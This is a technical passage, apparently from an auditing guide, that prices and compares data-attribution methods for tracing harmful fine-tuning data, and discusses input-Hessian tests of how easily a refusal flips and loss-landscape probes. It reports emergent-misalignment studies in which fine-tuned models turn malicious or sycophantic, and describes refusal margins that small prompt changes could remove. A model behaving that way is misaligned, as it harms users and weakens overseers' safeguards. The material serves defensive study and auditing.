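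That advantage disappears as the candidate set grows, because the method runs the model on every candidate at every draw. With 2,000 draws, running the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million candidate tokens would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, not counting the sampling steps. For fewer than roughly 260,000 tokens, these runs would take less than the 50 GPU-hours needed to fit EK-FAC. The method may suit an auditor who already has a few hundred suspect documents and wants to know which passages matter, but its accuracy on large language models is still unproven.

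### Pricing the search

For the 70-billion-parameter model, at the earlier rate of 3.4 million tokens per GPU-hour, the main steps take:

| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Fit EK-FAC once | 50 |
| Score 10 million fine-tuning tokens | 3 |
| Score 10 billion filtered pretraining tokens | 2,900 |
| Score all 15 trillion pretraining tokens | 4.4 million |
| Verify by fine-tuning 15 times on 10 million tokens | 44 |

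The verification row covers training runs with five seeds on each of three datasets: the full data, the data without the top-scoring documents, and the data without randomly chosen documents. Scoring the entire pretraining set takes as much compute as training did, because both need a gradient for every token.

Measured times support these estimates. Li, Le and colleagues needed 68 hours on one H200, which computes about as fast as an H100, to process 2.2 million examples with a 7-billion-parameter model. The rule used here gives 66 hours if every example has their maximum length of 1,024 tokens. They needed about 360 to 400 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million examples of up to 512 tokens. The rule gives 570 GPU-hours if every example is full length, but many were probably shorter.

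Beyond about 170 million tokens, scoring takes more compute than fitting the curvature, so a better filter saves more compute than a faster curvature method. Reducing 15 trillion tokens to 10 billion means keeping one in 1,500. Filtering the full set with even a small embedding model of 100 million parameters would take about 2,100 GPU-hours, so keyword search, or an index the company already has, is a more sensible first pass.

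It also helps to collect all the queries before scoring starts, because once the software has a document's gradient, comparing it with another query takes almost no extra compute. Memory limits how many queries can be scored together, since each query's vector is as large as the model. Grosse and colleagues compressed their query vectors by storing a low-rank approximation for each layer. At rank 32, this would shrink the vectors about a hundredfold for layers the size of those in the previous section's example.

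An auditor who expects more queries can store compressed gradients for the documents instead. LoRIF does this by approximating each layer's gradient with the product of two thin matrices. For the 3.8 million examples above, its index took up between 334 gigabytes and 1.3 terabytes, and answering 1,000 queries took 4 to 14 minutes. On GPT-2, EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 queries. LoRIF's most accurate version took under five minutes after six hours of preparation, but had a lower LDS (0.34, compared with 0.39 for EK-FAC). The index is probably unnecessary for an audit with a single list of queries.

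MAGIC is worth considering only for fine-tuning data. At 131,000 tokens per update, 10 million tokens make 76 updates. Quirke and colleagues describe a version whose storage grows with the square root of the number of updates, so it might store about nine intermediate states. Each would take 840 gigabytes for the weights and the optimiser's two running averages in 32-bit numbers, or 7.6 terabytes in all. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights, as Quirke and colleagues did in the biosecurity test, greatly reduces this. Each behaviour needs its own backward pass through training.

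Staff time may cost more than the smaller searches. Quirke and colleagues completed EK-FAC attributions on models of up to 14 billion parameters, using unmodified software on one server with eight A100 processors. Neither Bergson nor Kronfluence, the library that Dai and colleagues used, covers the expert layers in recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. An auditor should ask about the architecture before agreeing a price, because adapting the software to such a model could take longer than the search.

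## Replacing influence functions with cheaper methods

An auditor searching fine-tuning data for the cause of a harmful behaviour can often find it without computing curvature, and sometimes without gradients either. In most published comparisons, scores that take less compute did about as well as influence functions or better. They are weakest at finding training data that does not look harmful, such as wrong arithmetic answers that make a model malicious in general.

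### What dropping the curvature loses and saves

Gradient similarity scores a document by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient, or by the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product is the influence formula without the inverse Hessian. In the two-weight example, suppose the query's gradient is (3, −1). Its dot product with each document's gradient, (2, 1) and (1, −2), is 5, so gradient similarity ranks the documents equally. With the inverse Hessian, the first document scores 0.45 and the second still scores 5.

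Damping narrows this gap, because influence reduces to gradient similarity as the damping grows, as Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence*. The two scores are 0.43 and 3.1 with a damping of 0.6, and 0.045 and 0.050 with a damping of 100. An auditor who would have used heavy damping anyway therefore loses little by dropping the curvature.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the alternatives take roughly this much compute:

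| Method | Access to the model | GPU-hours for 10 million fine-tuning tokens | GPU-hours for 10 billion pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | None | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Content classifier with 7 billion parameters | None | 0.1 | 100 |
| Vector filter | Activations | 1 | 970 |
| Projection difference | Activations and the model's own answers | 2.4 | Needs prompts and answers |
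| Gradient similarity | Gradients | 3 | 2,900 |
| EK-FAC influence | Gradients | 53 | 2,950 |

The vector filter and projection difference both measure activations along a chosen direction. Both need only a forward pass, which takes a third of the compute of a gradient. On a small fine-tuning set, dropping the curvature saves nearly all the compute and more than a terabyte of memory. On 10 billion tokens, it saves less than 2% of the compute, and only a method without gradients saves much.

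### Keyword search and content classifiers

Keyword search, which had mixed results on grammar and facts, can find harmful data only if it contains recognisable vocabulary. A content classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text, can also catch harm expressed in ordinary words.

In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues compared the two on toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and measured the average toxicity of the worst of 25 completions per prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering the training data with a word list lowered this from 0.56 to 0.41, and filtering with a toxicity classifier lowered it to 0.34.

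*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* argues that classifiers take a lot of computation to train and cover only predefined categories of harm. The training computation matters little to an auditor if a suitable classifier already exists. The fixed categories are a bigger problem, because a new kind of harmful behaviour may come from text that fits none of them.

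### From influence functions to projections

Unlike classifiers, projection methods use the model under audit. They project its activations onto a direction v that represents a trait such as malice. Researchers usually find v by comparing activations on answers that show the trait with those on answers that do not.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive these methods from influence functions. They begin by changing the query. Instead of the probability of a particular answer, they measure v·a, the activation a at one layer projected onto v. Let J_q describe how the query's activations change with each weight, and J_d do the same for a training document. If s is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations, the chain rule gives the influence on the concept:

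influence = −vᵀ J_q H⁻¹ J_dᵀ s

This full version is called Concept Influence, and it takes as long as ordinary influence functions. Two replacements then simplify it:

1. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives −vᵀ(J_q J_dᵀ)s, which is gradient similarity for a concept.
2. Replacing the product J_q J_dᵀ with the identity matrix as well gives −vᵀs.

The vector −s is the direction in which training on the document would push its activations. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. Projecting this onto v gives the projection difference:

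v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

The vector filter also drops the model's own answer, leaving v · a(training answer). This avoids generating an answer to every training prompt, but it can give a harmless answer a high score because its subject is dark. For example, an accurate account of a murder might measure 3.0 along v and the model's own account 2.9, while a dangerous medical answer measures 2.0 and the model's own careful answer −0.5. The vector filter would rank the murder account first, at 3.0 against 2.0, whereas projection difference would rank the medical answer first, at 2.5 against 0.1.

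Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations, but neither identity replacement comes with an error bound. The product J_q J_dᵀ describes how a push on the activations for one text affects those for another. Its off-diagonal entries can turn a push towards "wrong answer" on a mathematics problem into one towards "malice" on a question about revenge. Replacing the product with the identity matrix counts only a push along v itself, so a projection will miss any harm that spreads through such indirect links.

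### Experiments on emergent misalignment

Harm does spread this way in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In the experiment that gave the phenomenon its name, a model trained to write insecure code also began to advocate harming people.

Kowal and colleagues tested their methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They then ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" or sycophancy.

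Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the trait substantially. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model worse than training on everything. For insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 with the full set to about 10 with the top-ranked subset. Concept Influence did best for evil on Qwen. The projections beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with medical advice and opinions.

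The scores that need less compute were least reliable on flawed mathematics. In one example, someone sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving a total of 144 instead of 72. Nothing in this text is malicious, and the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful half of such data. Projection difference worked better but was less reliable than the gradient methods.

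The times for scoring 1,000 examples were:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

These times exclude inverting the curvature. The vector filter was 20 times as fast as influence functions, but based on the operation count it should be only about three times as fast. Much of the difference probably comes from the software, which processed gradients one example at a time, so an auditor with efficient gradient code should expect a smaller speedup.

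The comparison may also favour the projections. The evil direction and the scoring method both came from Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors, so they probably share a definition of evil. The influence functions used only the attention layers, although Kowal and colleagues saw similar performance when they included other layers.

They also tested the vector filter on OpenAssistant, a real dataset that its creators found to be 2% to 3% toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful to developers choosing data, but the changes in the evil score are small on a 100-point scale.

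### Gradient similarity against a harm classifier

Jaburi and colleagues (2025) had already compared attribution with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers. They ranked bad medical advice by its influence on misaligned answers, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. According to Quirke and colleagues, this reduced emergent misalignment as much as filtering with WildGuard, and in some cases more. Epifano (2026) notes in *Correct, Don't Delete* that a plain dot product of gradients matched EK-FAC in Jaburi and colleagues' study. The auditor could therefore have used WildGuard without computing curvature or gradients.

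A later study by several of the same researchers, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), found a case where attribution adds more. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. Every example was harmful, so the task was to find the ones that mattered most. They repeated each retraining 12 times, using four initialisations and three data orders.

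With bad career advice, about 45% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this:

| Method | Misalignment after removing the top 20% | After removing the bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | About 40% | Almost 55% |
| WildGuard | No significant change | About 47% |

Gradient similarity was only slightly worse than EK-FAC across the three subjects, even with heavily compressed gradients. WildGuard did much better when the researchers mixed good advice with bad, separating the two almost perfectly and changing the misalignment rate about as much as EK-FAC did. A classifier is enough to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, at least when the harm is visible, but it is poor at identifying which harmful examples did the most damage.

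The most damaging examples also varied between models. For career and education advice, the rankings from two models were sometimes negatively correlated, while rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. An auditor who scores the data with a different model to save compute may therefore select the wrong examples.

### Judges and probes

A large language model can also act as the classifier, reading each document and scoring it against a written description of the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared such a judge with other methods on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed 6,000 examples before retraining:

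| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

The probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, works much like a vector filter. The activation-shift method compares how fine-tuning changed the activations on each document with how it changed them on the behaviour. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation-shift method but reduced misalignment much less, so the share of bad examples a method finds is not enough to judge it by.

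Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines why the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The model had learned this behavior during training on 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked as the most likely causes cut harmful compliance by 63%, more than a gradient method or a language-model judge achieved. With the smallest number of removals, however, the probe did worse than both.

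Scoring took 12 GPU-hours with the probe, 128 with the gradient method and $500 in fees with the judge. The probe's figure excludes the search for suitable examples to build it, which involved 8,000 prompts and about 3.2 million generated answers, but the gradient method used the same examples. A judge doesn't require that search, but if it runs on an outside company's servers, the developer has to agree to send its training data there.

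### Adapting influence functions to toxic text

Standard influence functions can do badly when the query is poorly designed. For example, Coalson and colleagues averaged the gradients of many toxic completions, ranked the training examples by influence on those completions, removed the top ones and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half lowered it by only 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

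They traced part of the problem to common words and punctuation, which can have high influence on any completion, toxic or not. IF-Guide therefore subtracts the average gradient of harmless completions from that of toxic ones:

score = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_token

It also scores each token separately, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. It then selects up to 2% of all tokens, favouring documents with many high scores, and includes the tokens on either side of each high-scoring one.

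The last change is to training, where IF-Guide penalises the model for predicting the selected tokens instead of deleting them. Toxicity fell to 0.10, compared with 0.34 for the classifier filter. The classifier's selections were only deleted, so this difference does not measure how well influence scores find toxic text relative to a classifier. A fair test would penalise both selections in the same way.

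Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 145 GPU-hours, around 30 times the estimate from the operation count. Scoring each token separately adds work, and small models often use a large processor inefficiently. Using Pythia-160M as a stand-in, along with faster arithmetic, cut this to 7.5 hours. The stand-in worked for toxicity, but given Paulo and colleagues' results, it may not work for emergent misalignment.

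### Choosing a method and confirming the result

It makes sense to start with the scores that take little compute. For fine-tuning data, a keyword search and a classifier need no access to the model, and a vector filter on the 70-billion-parameter model takes about one GPU-hour. Projections can also run on the model before it is fine-tuned, so Kowal and colleagues suggest using them to anticipate a dataset's effects.

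The auditor should escalate when the harmful data does not resemble the harmful behaviour. Typical signs are misbehaviour on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data, or top-ranked documents that look no worse than a random sample. The next step is gradient similarity, which takes about 3 GPU-hours. EK-FAC takes another 50 and is worth trying if gradient similarity finds nothing or if a serious finding depends on the exact ranking.

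The auditor should confirm any method's result by retraining. The previous section estimated the compute for a check with five seeds on each of three versions of the fine-tuning data. Adding a fourth version lets the auditor test the low-compute score and the gradient score separately, and brings the total to 20 runs of about 3 GPU-hours each, or about 60 GPU-hours. The check then takes more compute than the search, as Rosser and Lee also found. For pretraining data, Dai and colleagues trained 270 small models to validate their scores and would not have had the compute for the same test at a larger scale.

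Five seeds are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad medical advice from a fine-tuning set, misalignment fell by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 points from three seeds. If the variation between seeds stayed the same, five seeds would narrow the interval to plus or minus about 1.8 points, which is still slightly too wide to distinguish this effect from zero.

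A small effect does not show that the deleted documents played no part in the behaviour, either. Epifano knew which examples were bad, yet deleting half of them lowered misalignment only from 28.5% to 26.3%, presumably because the remaining half had the same effect. Replacing the deleted half with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. Deleting documents may fail to remove some behaviours for a different reason. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of a general fine-tuning set for seven behaviours, and in most cases this worked no better than random removal, with refusing harmful requests the main exception. They suspect that the model had already learned most of the other behaviours before fine-tuning, which only brought them out.

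The fallback from the previous section, correcting the suspect answers, needs a control that corrects the same number of randomly chosen documents, because good answers can reduce misalignment wherever they appear. In Epifano's experiment, deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical questions also helped, though less than correcting the bad examples themselves. Running five seeds each for the correction and its control would bring the total to 30 runs, or about 90 GPU-hours.

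## Testing sensitivity to inputs with input Hessians

The input Hessian is meant to show how easily a change of prompt could switch a behaviour on or off. However, most of the evidence for it comes from image models, and an auditor could run a language model on four to six altered prompts and look at the answers using the same compute as one input HVP.

### When the gradient is misleading

Placed end to end, the embeddings of a prompt's tokens form one long vector, x. If f is an output of the model, such as its loss on a particular answer, and δ is a small change in the embeddings, then

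f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of f with respect to x and H is the input Hessian. For 500 tokens with 8,192 numbers each, x has 4.1 million entries and H has 1.7 × 10¹³. Each prompt has its own matrix.

For safety work, a convenient output is the refusal margin, the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. Refusal is more likely than compliance when the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is 2 for some harmful request, and only two directions in embedding space matter. The gradient is (0.1, 0), and the input Hessian has the rows (0, 0) and (0, −16). To first order, the margin falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, so reaching zero would take a step of length 20. With the second-order term, a step of 0.5 either way along the second direction is enough, because ½ × 16 × 0.5² = 2. An auditor who checked only the gradient would wrongly report that the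 refusal was stable.

Curvature does not fix every vanishing gradient. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue for second-order methods using the example of log(1 + eᶻ), which is almost flat when z is far below zero and rises steadily once z is positive. The loss on a choice between two answers has this form, with z equal to minus the margin. Suppose the model refuses with a probability of 99.9%, which is a margin of 6.9, and each unit of distance lowers the margin by 1. The model is then evenly split after a step of 6.9. Extrapolating from the gradient of the loss puts that point at about 690, and adding the curvature of the loss puts it at 36. The gradient of the margin gives the right answer without second derivatives, so it makes sense to switch from the loss to the margin before computing curvature.

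### Trace, largest eigenvalue and normalised curvature

Input HVPs work like weight HVPs, except that the auditor perturbs the embeddings instead of the weights. Each prompt's output depends only on its own embeddings, so one run over a batch gives a separate HVP for every prompt. Memory is no longer a problem, because a vector for a 500-token prompt takes only 16 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace of the input Hessian, which determines how random noise in the embeddings changes the output on average. Multiplying the probe and its HVP entry by entry and summing one token's entries estimates that token's share of the trace. But the trace can be positive even when one direction is dangerous. If the margin's Hessian has 4.1 million eigenvalues of 0.0001 and one of −16, the trace is about 394. Random noise would then strengthen the refusal on average, but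 a short step along the eigenvector for −16 would still remove it.

The auditor can find such a direction with power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. For the two-weight Hessian used earlier, with rows (9, 4) and (4, 3), the curvature along the starting vector (1, 0) is 9. After one multiplication it is 10.98, close to the maximum of 11. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so it can miss a negative eigenvalue that is smaller in absolute value but matters more. The Lanczos algorithm avoids this problem with a similar number of HVPs, and re-orthogonalisation is practical here because storing 50 vectors for one prompt takes only 0.8 gigabytes.

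Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, propose dividing the curvature by the size of the gradient:

C = ‖H‖ / (‖g‖ + ε)

Here ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the gradient's length removes the effect of scale. If one model's output is three times another's everywhere, its gradient and Hessian are also three times as large, even though its shape is no more curved. The normalised value is the same for both. Srinivas and colleagues also found that the normalised value was stable between training and test images, while the ordinary Hessian norm was not.

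Normalised curvature, C, indicates how far to trust a gradient. Over a short step, the gradient changes by at most about C times the step length, as a fraction of its original size. In the ridge example C is 16/0.1 = 160, so a step of 1/160 can change the gradient by as much as its own length. But C becomes very large whenever the gradient is tiny. A prompt with a gradient of 0.000001 and a curvature of 0.001 has a C of about 1,000, yet a step of length 1 would change its margin by only about 0.0005. An auditor should therefore report the raw curvature as well.

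### Robustness research on image models

Researchers first became interested in input curvature because tiny changes to a picture easily fool image classifiers. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the model on such altered pictures and takes a lot of compute. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead penalised the size of the input Hessian during training, estimating it by finite differences. According to Srinivas and colleagues, the resulting models were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Srinivas and colleagues later designed the network itself to have lower curvature, which also improved robustness and took a fraction of the compute of adversarial training. This is reasonable evidence that curvature affects robustness to small changes in images, but the analysis by Srinivas and colleagues leaves out self-attention, the core of a language model.

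If weight curvature determined input curvature, an auditor could measure the weights once instead of testing every prompt. The two are related because a network's first layer multiplies weights by inputs. If W is the weight matrix, changing the input x by δ changes the layer's output by Wδ. Changing the weights by Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² changes the output for x by the same amount. So if small changes in the weights barely change the loss, the matching changes in the input cannot change it much either. This correspondence is looser in a transformer, where the same weights process every token.

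Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, build on earlier bounds of this kind. They compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, with different constant learning rates. Larger learning rates favour flatter regions of weight space. Under their theorem, the run with the larger rate also ends, on average and approximately, with a smaller top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The theorem assumes that training is close to convergence, that the loss is smooth, and that a ratio of signal to sensitivity, summed over the layers, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

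The theorem is of little direct use in an audit because it compares averages over training runs and does not limit the curvature of a particular model at a particular prompt. Developers of large language models also usually lower the learning rate during training and use other optimisers. In the experiments, which used image models, flatter models gave more stable gradient-based explanations of their answers, but explanations based on standard attention often did not benefit. A flat weight spectrum therefore does not replace testing prompts.

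### Memorisation in diffusion models

The most detailed recent work on input curvature concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models sometimes reproduce training images, and a memorised image should sit on a narrow peak in the model's probability distribution.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained small models on between 128 and 10,240 images and tracked the average squared Frobenius norm of the input Hessian. They also generated 10,000 images at a time and counted how many were copies. Curvature on the training images rose with the share of copies but began rising before any copying started. For faces, the gap between curvature on training images and on held-out images was a better signal, and it opened as copying began to accelerate. Held-out loss did not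 signal the copying, since it kept falling throughout.

Once a model was copying heavily, an individual image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it. An auditor could therefore use average curvature to check whether a model has started to memorise, but not to rank images by risk. Even that check may come too late, because on ImageNet memorisation was already high when the relative gap peaked, which is the point where Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training.

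They also prove a bound on how much training on an image changes the model's loss on it. The main term is the curvature at that image in a model trained without it, multiplied by the squared distance to the nearest other training image. Computing this term requires retraining, and the bound also contains a constant that can grow with the number of training images, which could make it too loose to be useful for a large dataset. One step in the proof replaces the size of the Hessian with its square, which is valid only if the size is at least 1. The experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

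Curvature has been more successful at showing which part of an image is copied. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measures curvature separately at each point of a generated image. Memorised regions barely vary, so their curvature is high. If a pixel's value follows a bell curve, the curvature of its log-probability is one divided by its variance, so a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a curvature of 100, compared with 1 for a standard deviation of 1.

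A plain black background barely varies either, even if the model has copied nothing. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature of a baseline, either the same model without the text prompt or an earlier version of the model. They tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on images that were only partly copied, and scored each method by how closely the region it marked overlapped the copied region. Raw curvature scored 0.59, hardly better than marking the entire image (0.56). Subtracting the no-prompt baseline raised the score to 0.90, compared with 0.75 for an earlier method based on attention.

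In a separate comparison, one Hutchinson probe did nearly as well as 16, with an overlap of 0.88 compared with 0.92. One probe added 0.03 seconds to an image that took 1.08 seconds to generate, while 16 added 0.42 seconds. The estimate at any one pixel must be noisy with so few probes, but a copied region still stands out because it covers many pixels.

An auditor who only wants to know whether an image is a copy can skip the Hessian. Kim and Lee also compared the gradients of the log-probability with and without the prompt, and squared the difference. This detected 98.2% of memorised prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, the same as the curvature difference, but it located the copied region less accurately. Jeon, Kim and No (2025) had explained why a first-order quantity can stand in for curvature in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability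 Landscapes*. For a bell curve, the average squared gradient of the log-probability and the size of its curvature both equal one divided by the variance.

None of this carries over directly to text, because a language model assigns probabilities to discrete tokens and has no smooth density over embeddings. Subtracting the curvature of an earlier checkpoint would be an obvious experiment, but it is untested as a safety tool. The best-known curvature work on memorisation in language models, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), measures curvature over the weights rather than the inputs.

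### The few tests on language models

Few researchers have measured input curvature in language models, and there seems to be no published test of whether it predicts safety failures. The closest work is by Pramanik and colleagues, who estimate how much each token of a prompt contributed to the next word. Their score combines the input Hessian with the flow of attention and the effect of hiding the token. They tested it on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,000 texts that each joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. The score put more weight on the science passage than nine other methods did, and removing the curvature term made the score worse.

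These results are difficult to interpret. The paper defines the test score as the difference between two shares of a total of 1, so it cannot exceed 1, but the reported values reach 5.10. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers computed second-order terms only in the last six layers. The full method probes each token separately, which means at least 500 HVPs for a 500-token prompt, although the researchers use approximations to reduce this. Finding the words that led to an answer is also a different task from predicting whether a small change would overturn it.

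Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for factual errors that a model states confidently. They add random noise to the prompt's embeddings and compare the gradients over the last layer's weights before and after:

score = ‖g_clean‖ × (1 − cosine of the angle between g_clean and g_noisy)

Liew and colleagues tested this on questions that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, kept giving the same answer to. A wrong answer received a higher score than a right one in 70% to 78% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin over the best rival method ranged from 0.5 to about 12 percentage points. They acknowledge that the score may also flag correct but rare facts.

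This result is useful, but the score measures how the weight gradient responds to a change in input. That mixes input and weight derivatives, so it does not test the input Hessian. Liew and colleagues connect the score to weight curvature through a theorem that assumes a gradient of zero, but the score itself would then be zero. They report a correlation of 0.855 with the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian. However, changing the noise level a thousandfold made little difference in most of their tests, so the length of the clean gradient may explain much of the result. Scoring the same answers by gradient length alone would show how much the noise adds.

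Some prompt detectors use the word "curvature" in a different sense. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) detects about 99% of the adversarial prompts in its tests. It defines curvature as the angle between the vectors of two consecutive words, divided by the sum of their inverse lengths. Two vectors of length 2 at right angles would score 1.57. The vectors come from a small separate network trained to sort harmless prompts by dataset. The calculation uses neither second derivatives nor the model under audit. CurvaLID may be a good filter, but its detection rate is not evidence of whether input Hessians work.

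### Where the local expansion fails

Users change prompts by whole tokens, and the embeddings of two tokens may be far apart compared with the distance over which the expansion is accurate. Suppose that along the steep direction in the ridge example the margin is really

0.5 + 1.5e^(−16t²/3)

where t is the distance from the prompt. At t = 0 this has the same value, slope and curvature as before, namely 2, 0 and −16. If the nearest real substitution is at t = 0.6, the second-order estimate of the margin is −0.88, so the auditor expects the refusal to fail. The true margin is 0.72, and it never falls below 0.5 at any distance. The steepest direction may not lead to any real token at all, in which case even an accurate estimate describes a prompt that nobody can type.

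Curvature can also miss a real danger. Networks built from ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. Their raw outputs have zero curvature almost everywhere, and the second derivative does not exist at a kink. For example, a margin might stay at 2 up to a distance of 0.01 from the prompt and then fall by 100 per unit of distance. Its gradient and Hessian at the prompt are zero, yet the refusal fails at 0.03. A finite difference with a step larger than 0.01 would detect the drop, but an exact HVP would not. Most current language models use smooth activations, so their curvature is rarely exactly zero, but a smooth function with a very tight bend causes the same problem.

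Low curvature around one prompt also gives no assurance about distant ones. The same request in another language, or as part of a long conversation, is far from the original in embedding space. Finding failures on such inputs requires tests on a wide variety of real prompts, regardless of the local measurements.

### The token-swap check

Before relying on input curvature, an auditor can compare its predictions with what happens when real tokens change:

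1. Choose 100 prompts and 20 small substitutions for each, such as synonyms or alternative spellings. Each substitution should leave the number of tokens unchanged, so that the embeddings line up.
2. For each substitution, let δ be the new embeddings minus the old ones. Calculate the first-order prediction, gᵀδ, and the second-order prediction, gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, which takes one HVP.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt and record the actual change in the margin.
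4. Compare both predictions with the actual changes, in size as well as in rank.

In the example above, the first-order prediction for the substitution at 0.6 is 0, the second-order prediction is −2.88 and the actual change is −1.28. An auditor using curvature would have correctly marked this token as sensitive but overestimated the effect. If the second-order predictions are no closer to the actual changes than the first-order ones across the 2,000 substitutions, auditors have no reason to compute more Hessians for this model.

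Auditors can also run the model at a few points between the old and new embeddings, such as 10%, 25% and 50% of the way, to help find out why a prediction fails. If the prediction holds at 10% but fails at 100%, the step is too long for the expansion. If it fails at 10%, the cause may be a kink or a numerical error. With three of these points per substitution, the whole check takes about 1 GPU-hour on the 70-billion-parameter model.

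### Pricing the probes

For 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, at the earlier rate of 3.4 million tokens per GPU-hour:

| Measurement per prompt | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| One gradient | 1.5 |
| 10 Hutchinson probes | 29 |
| 20 Lanczos steps | 58 |
| 60 real substitutions | 29 |

The second and third rows assume finite differences. Software that computes gradients for the embeddings but not the weights reduces the figures in the first three rows by about a third. Ten probes are enough for a rough ranking of prompts. If ten equal eigenvalues dominate, the standard error of the trace estimate is about 14%, though cancellation between positive and negative eigenvalues can raise it, as with weights. The auditor should repeat a few prompts with different step sizes.

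The last row is the main argument against the probes. Real substitutions need only forward passes, so the compute for 10 probes would also cover 60 substitutions per prompt, or about 40 if the probes skip the weight gradients. Substitutions also need only black-box access if the model's interface returns probabilities, and the auditor can interpret their results without an expansion. But probes cover every token at once, which can help the auditor decide which parts of a long prompt to vary.

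It is therefore sensible to first compute the margin and its gradient for all 10,000 prompts, then try real substitutions, and use the probes only on important refusals where the gradient is suspiciously small. Running 10 probes on each of 500 such prompts would take about 1.5 GPU-hours.

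## Probing the loss landscape around a model's weights

A landscape probe moves a model's weights and records how its loss or refusal rate changes. Auditors could use such probes to judge how easily fine-tuning would remove a safeguard, but a short fine-tuning run followed by a count of refusals is more reliable and takes only about 0.1 GPU-hours on the 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers have learned more about memorisation from curvature, but a direct recitation test is still the better way to find out which documents a model can repeat.

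### Four probes, from least to most compute

The simplest probe plots behaviour along a random direction. The auditor draws a random vector d, adds multiples of it to the trained weights θ, and measures each altered model:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

The score S can be the loss on some text or the share of harmful requests the model answers. The plot needs only forward passes, so it works even for scores that have no gradient.

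Moving the weights in a random direction shows how the loss typically changes. To find the worst case, the auditor adjusts the direction d by gradient ascent to make the loss as high as possible, rescaling d to a fixed length after every step. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of fine-tuning.

Sharpness describes how much a very small step raises the loss, both typically and at worst. In the two-weight example, whose eigenvalues are 11 and 1, a step of length 1 from the lowest point raises the loss by 3 on average (half the trace divided by the number of weights) and by 5.5 at worst (half the top eigenvalue). The HVP methods described earlier estimate both numbers for a large model, but neither number describes how the loss changes further away.

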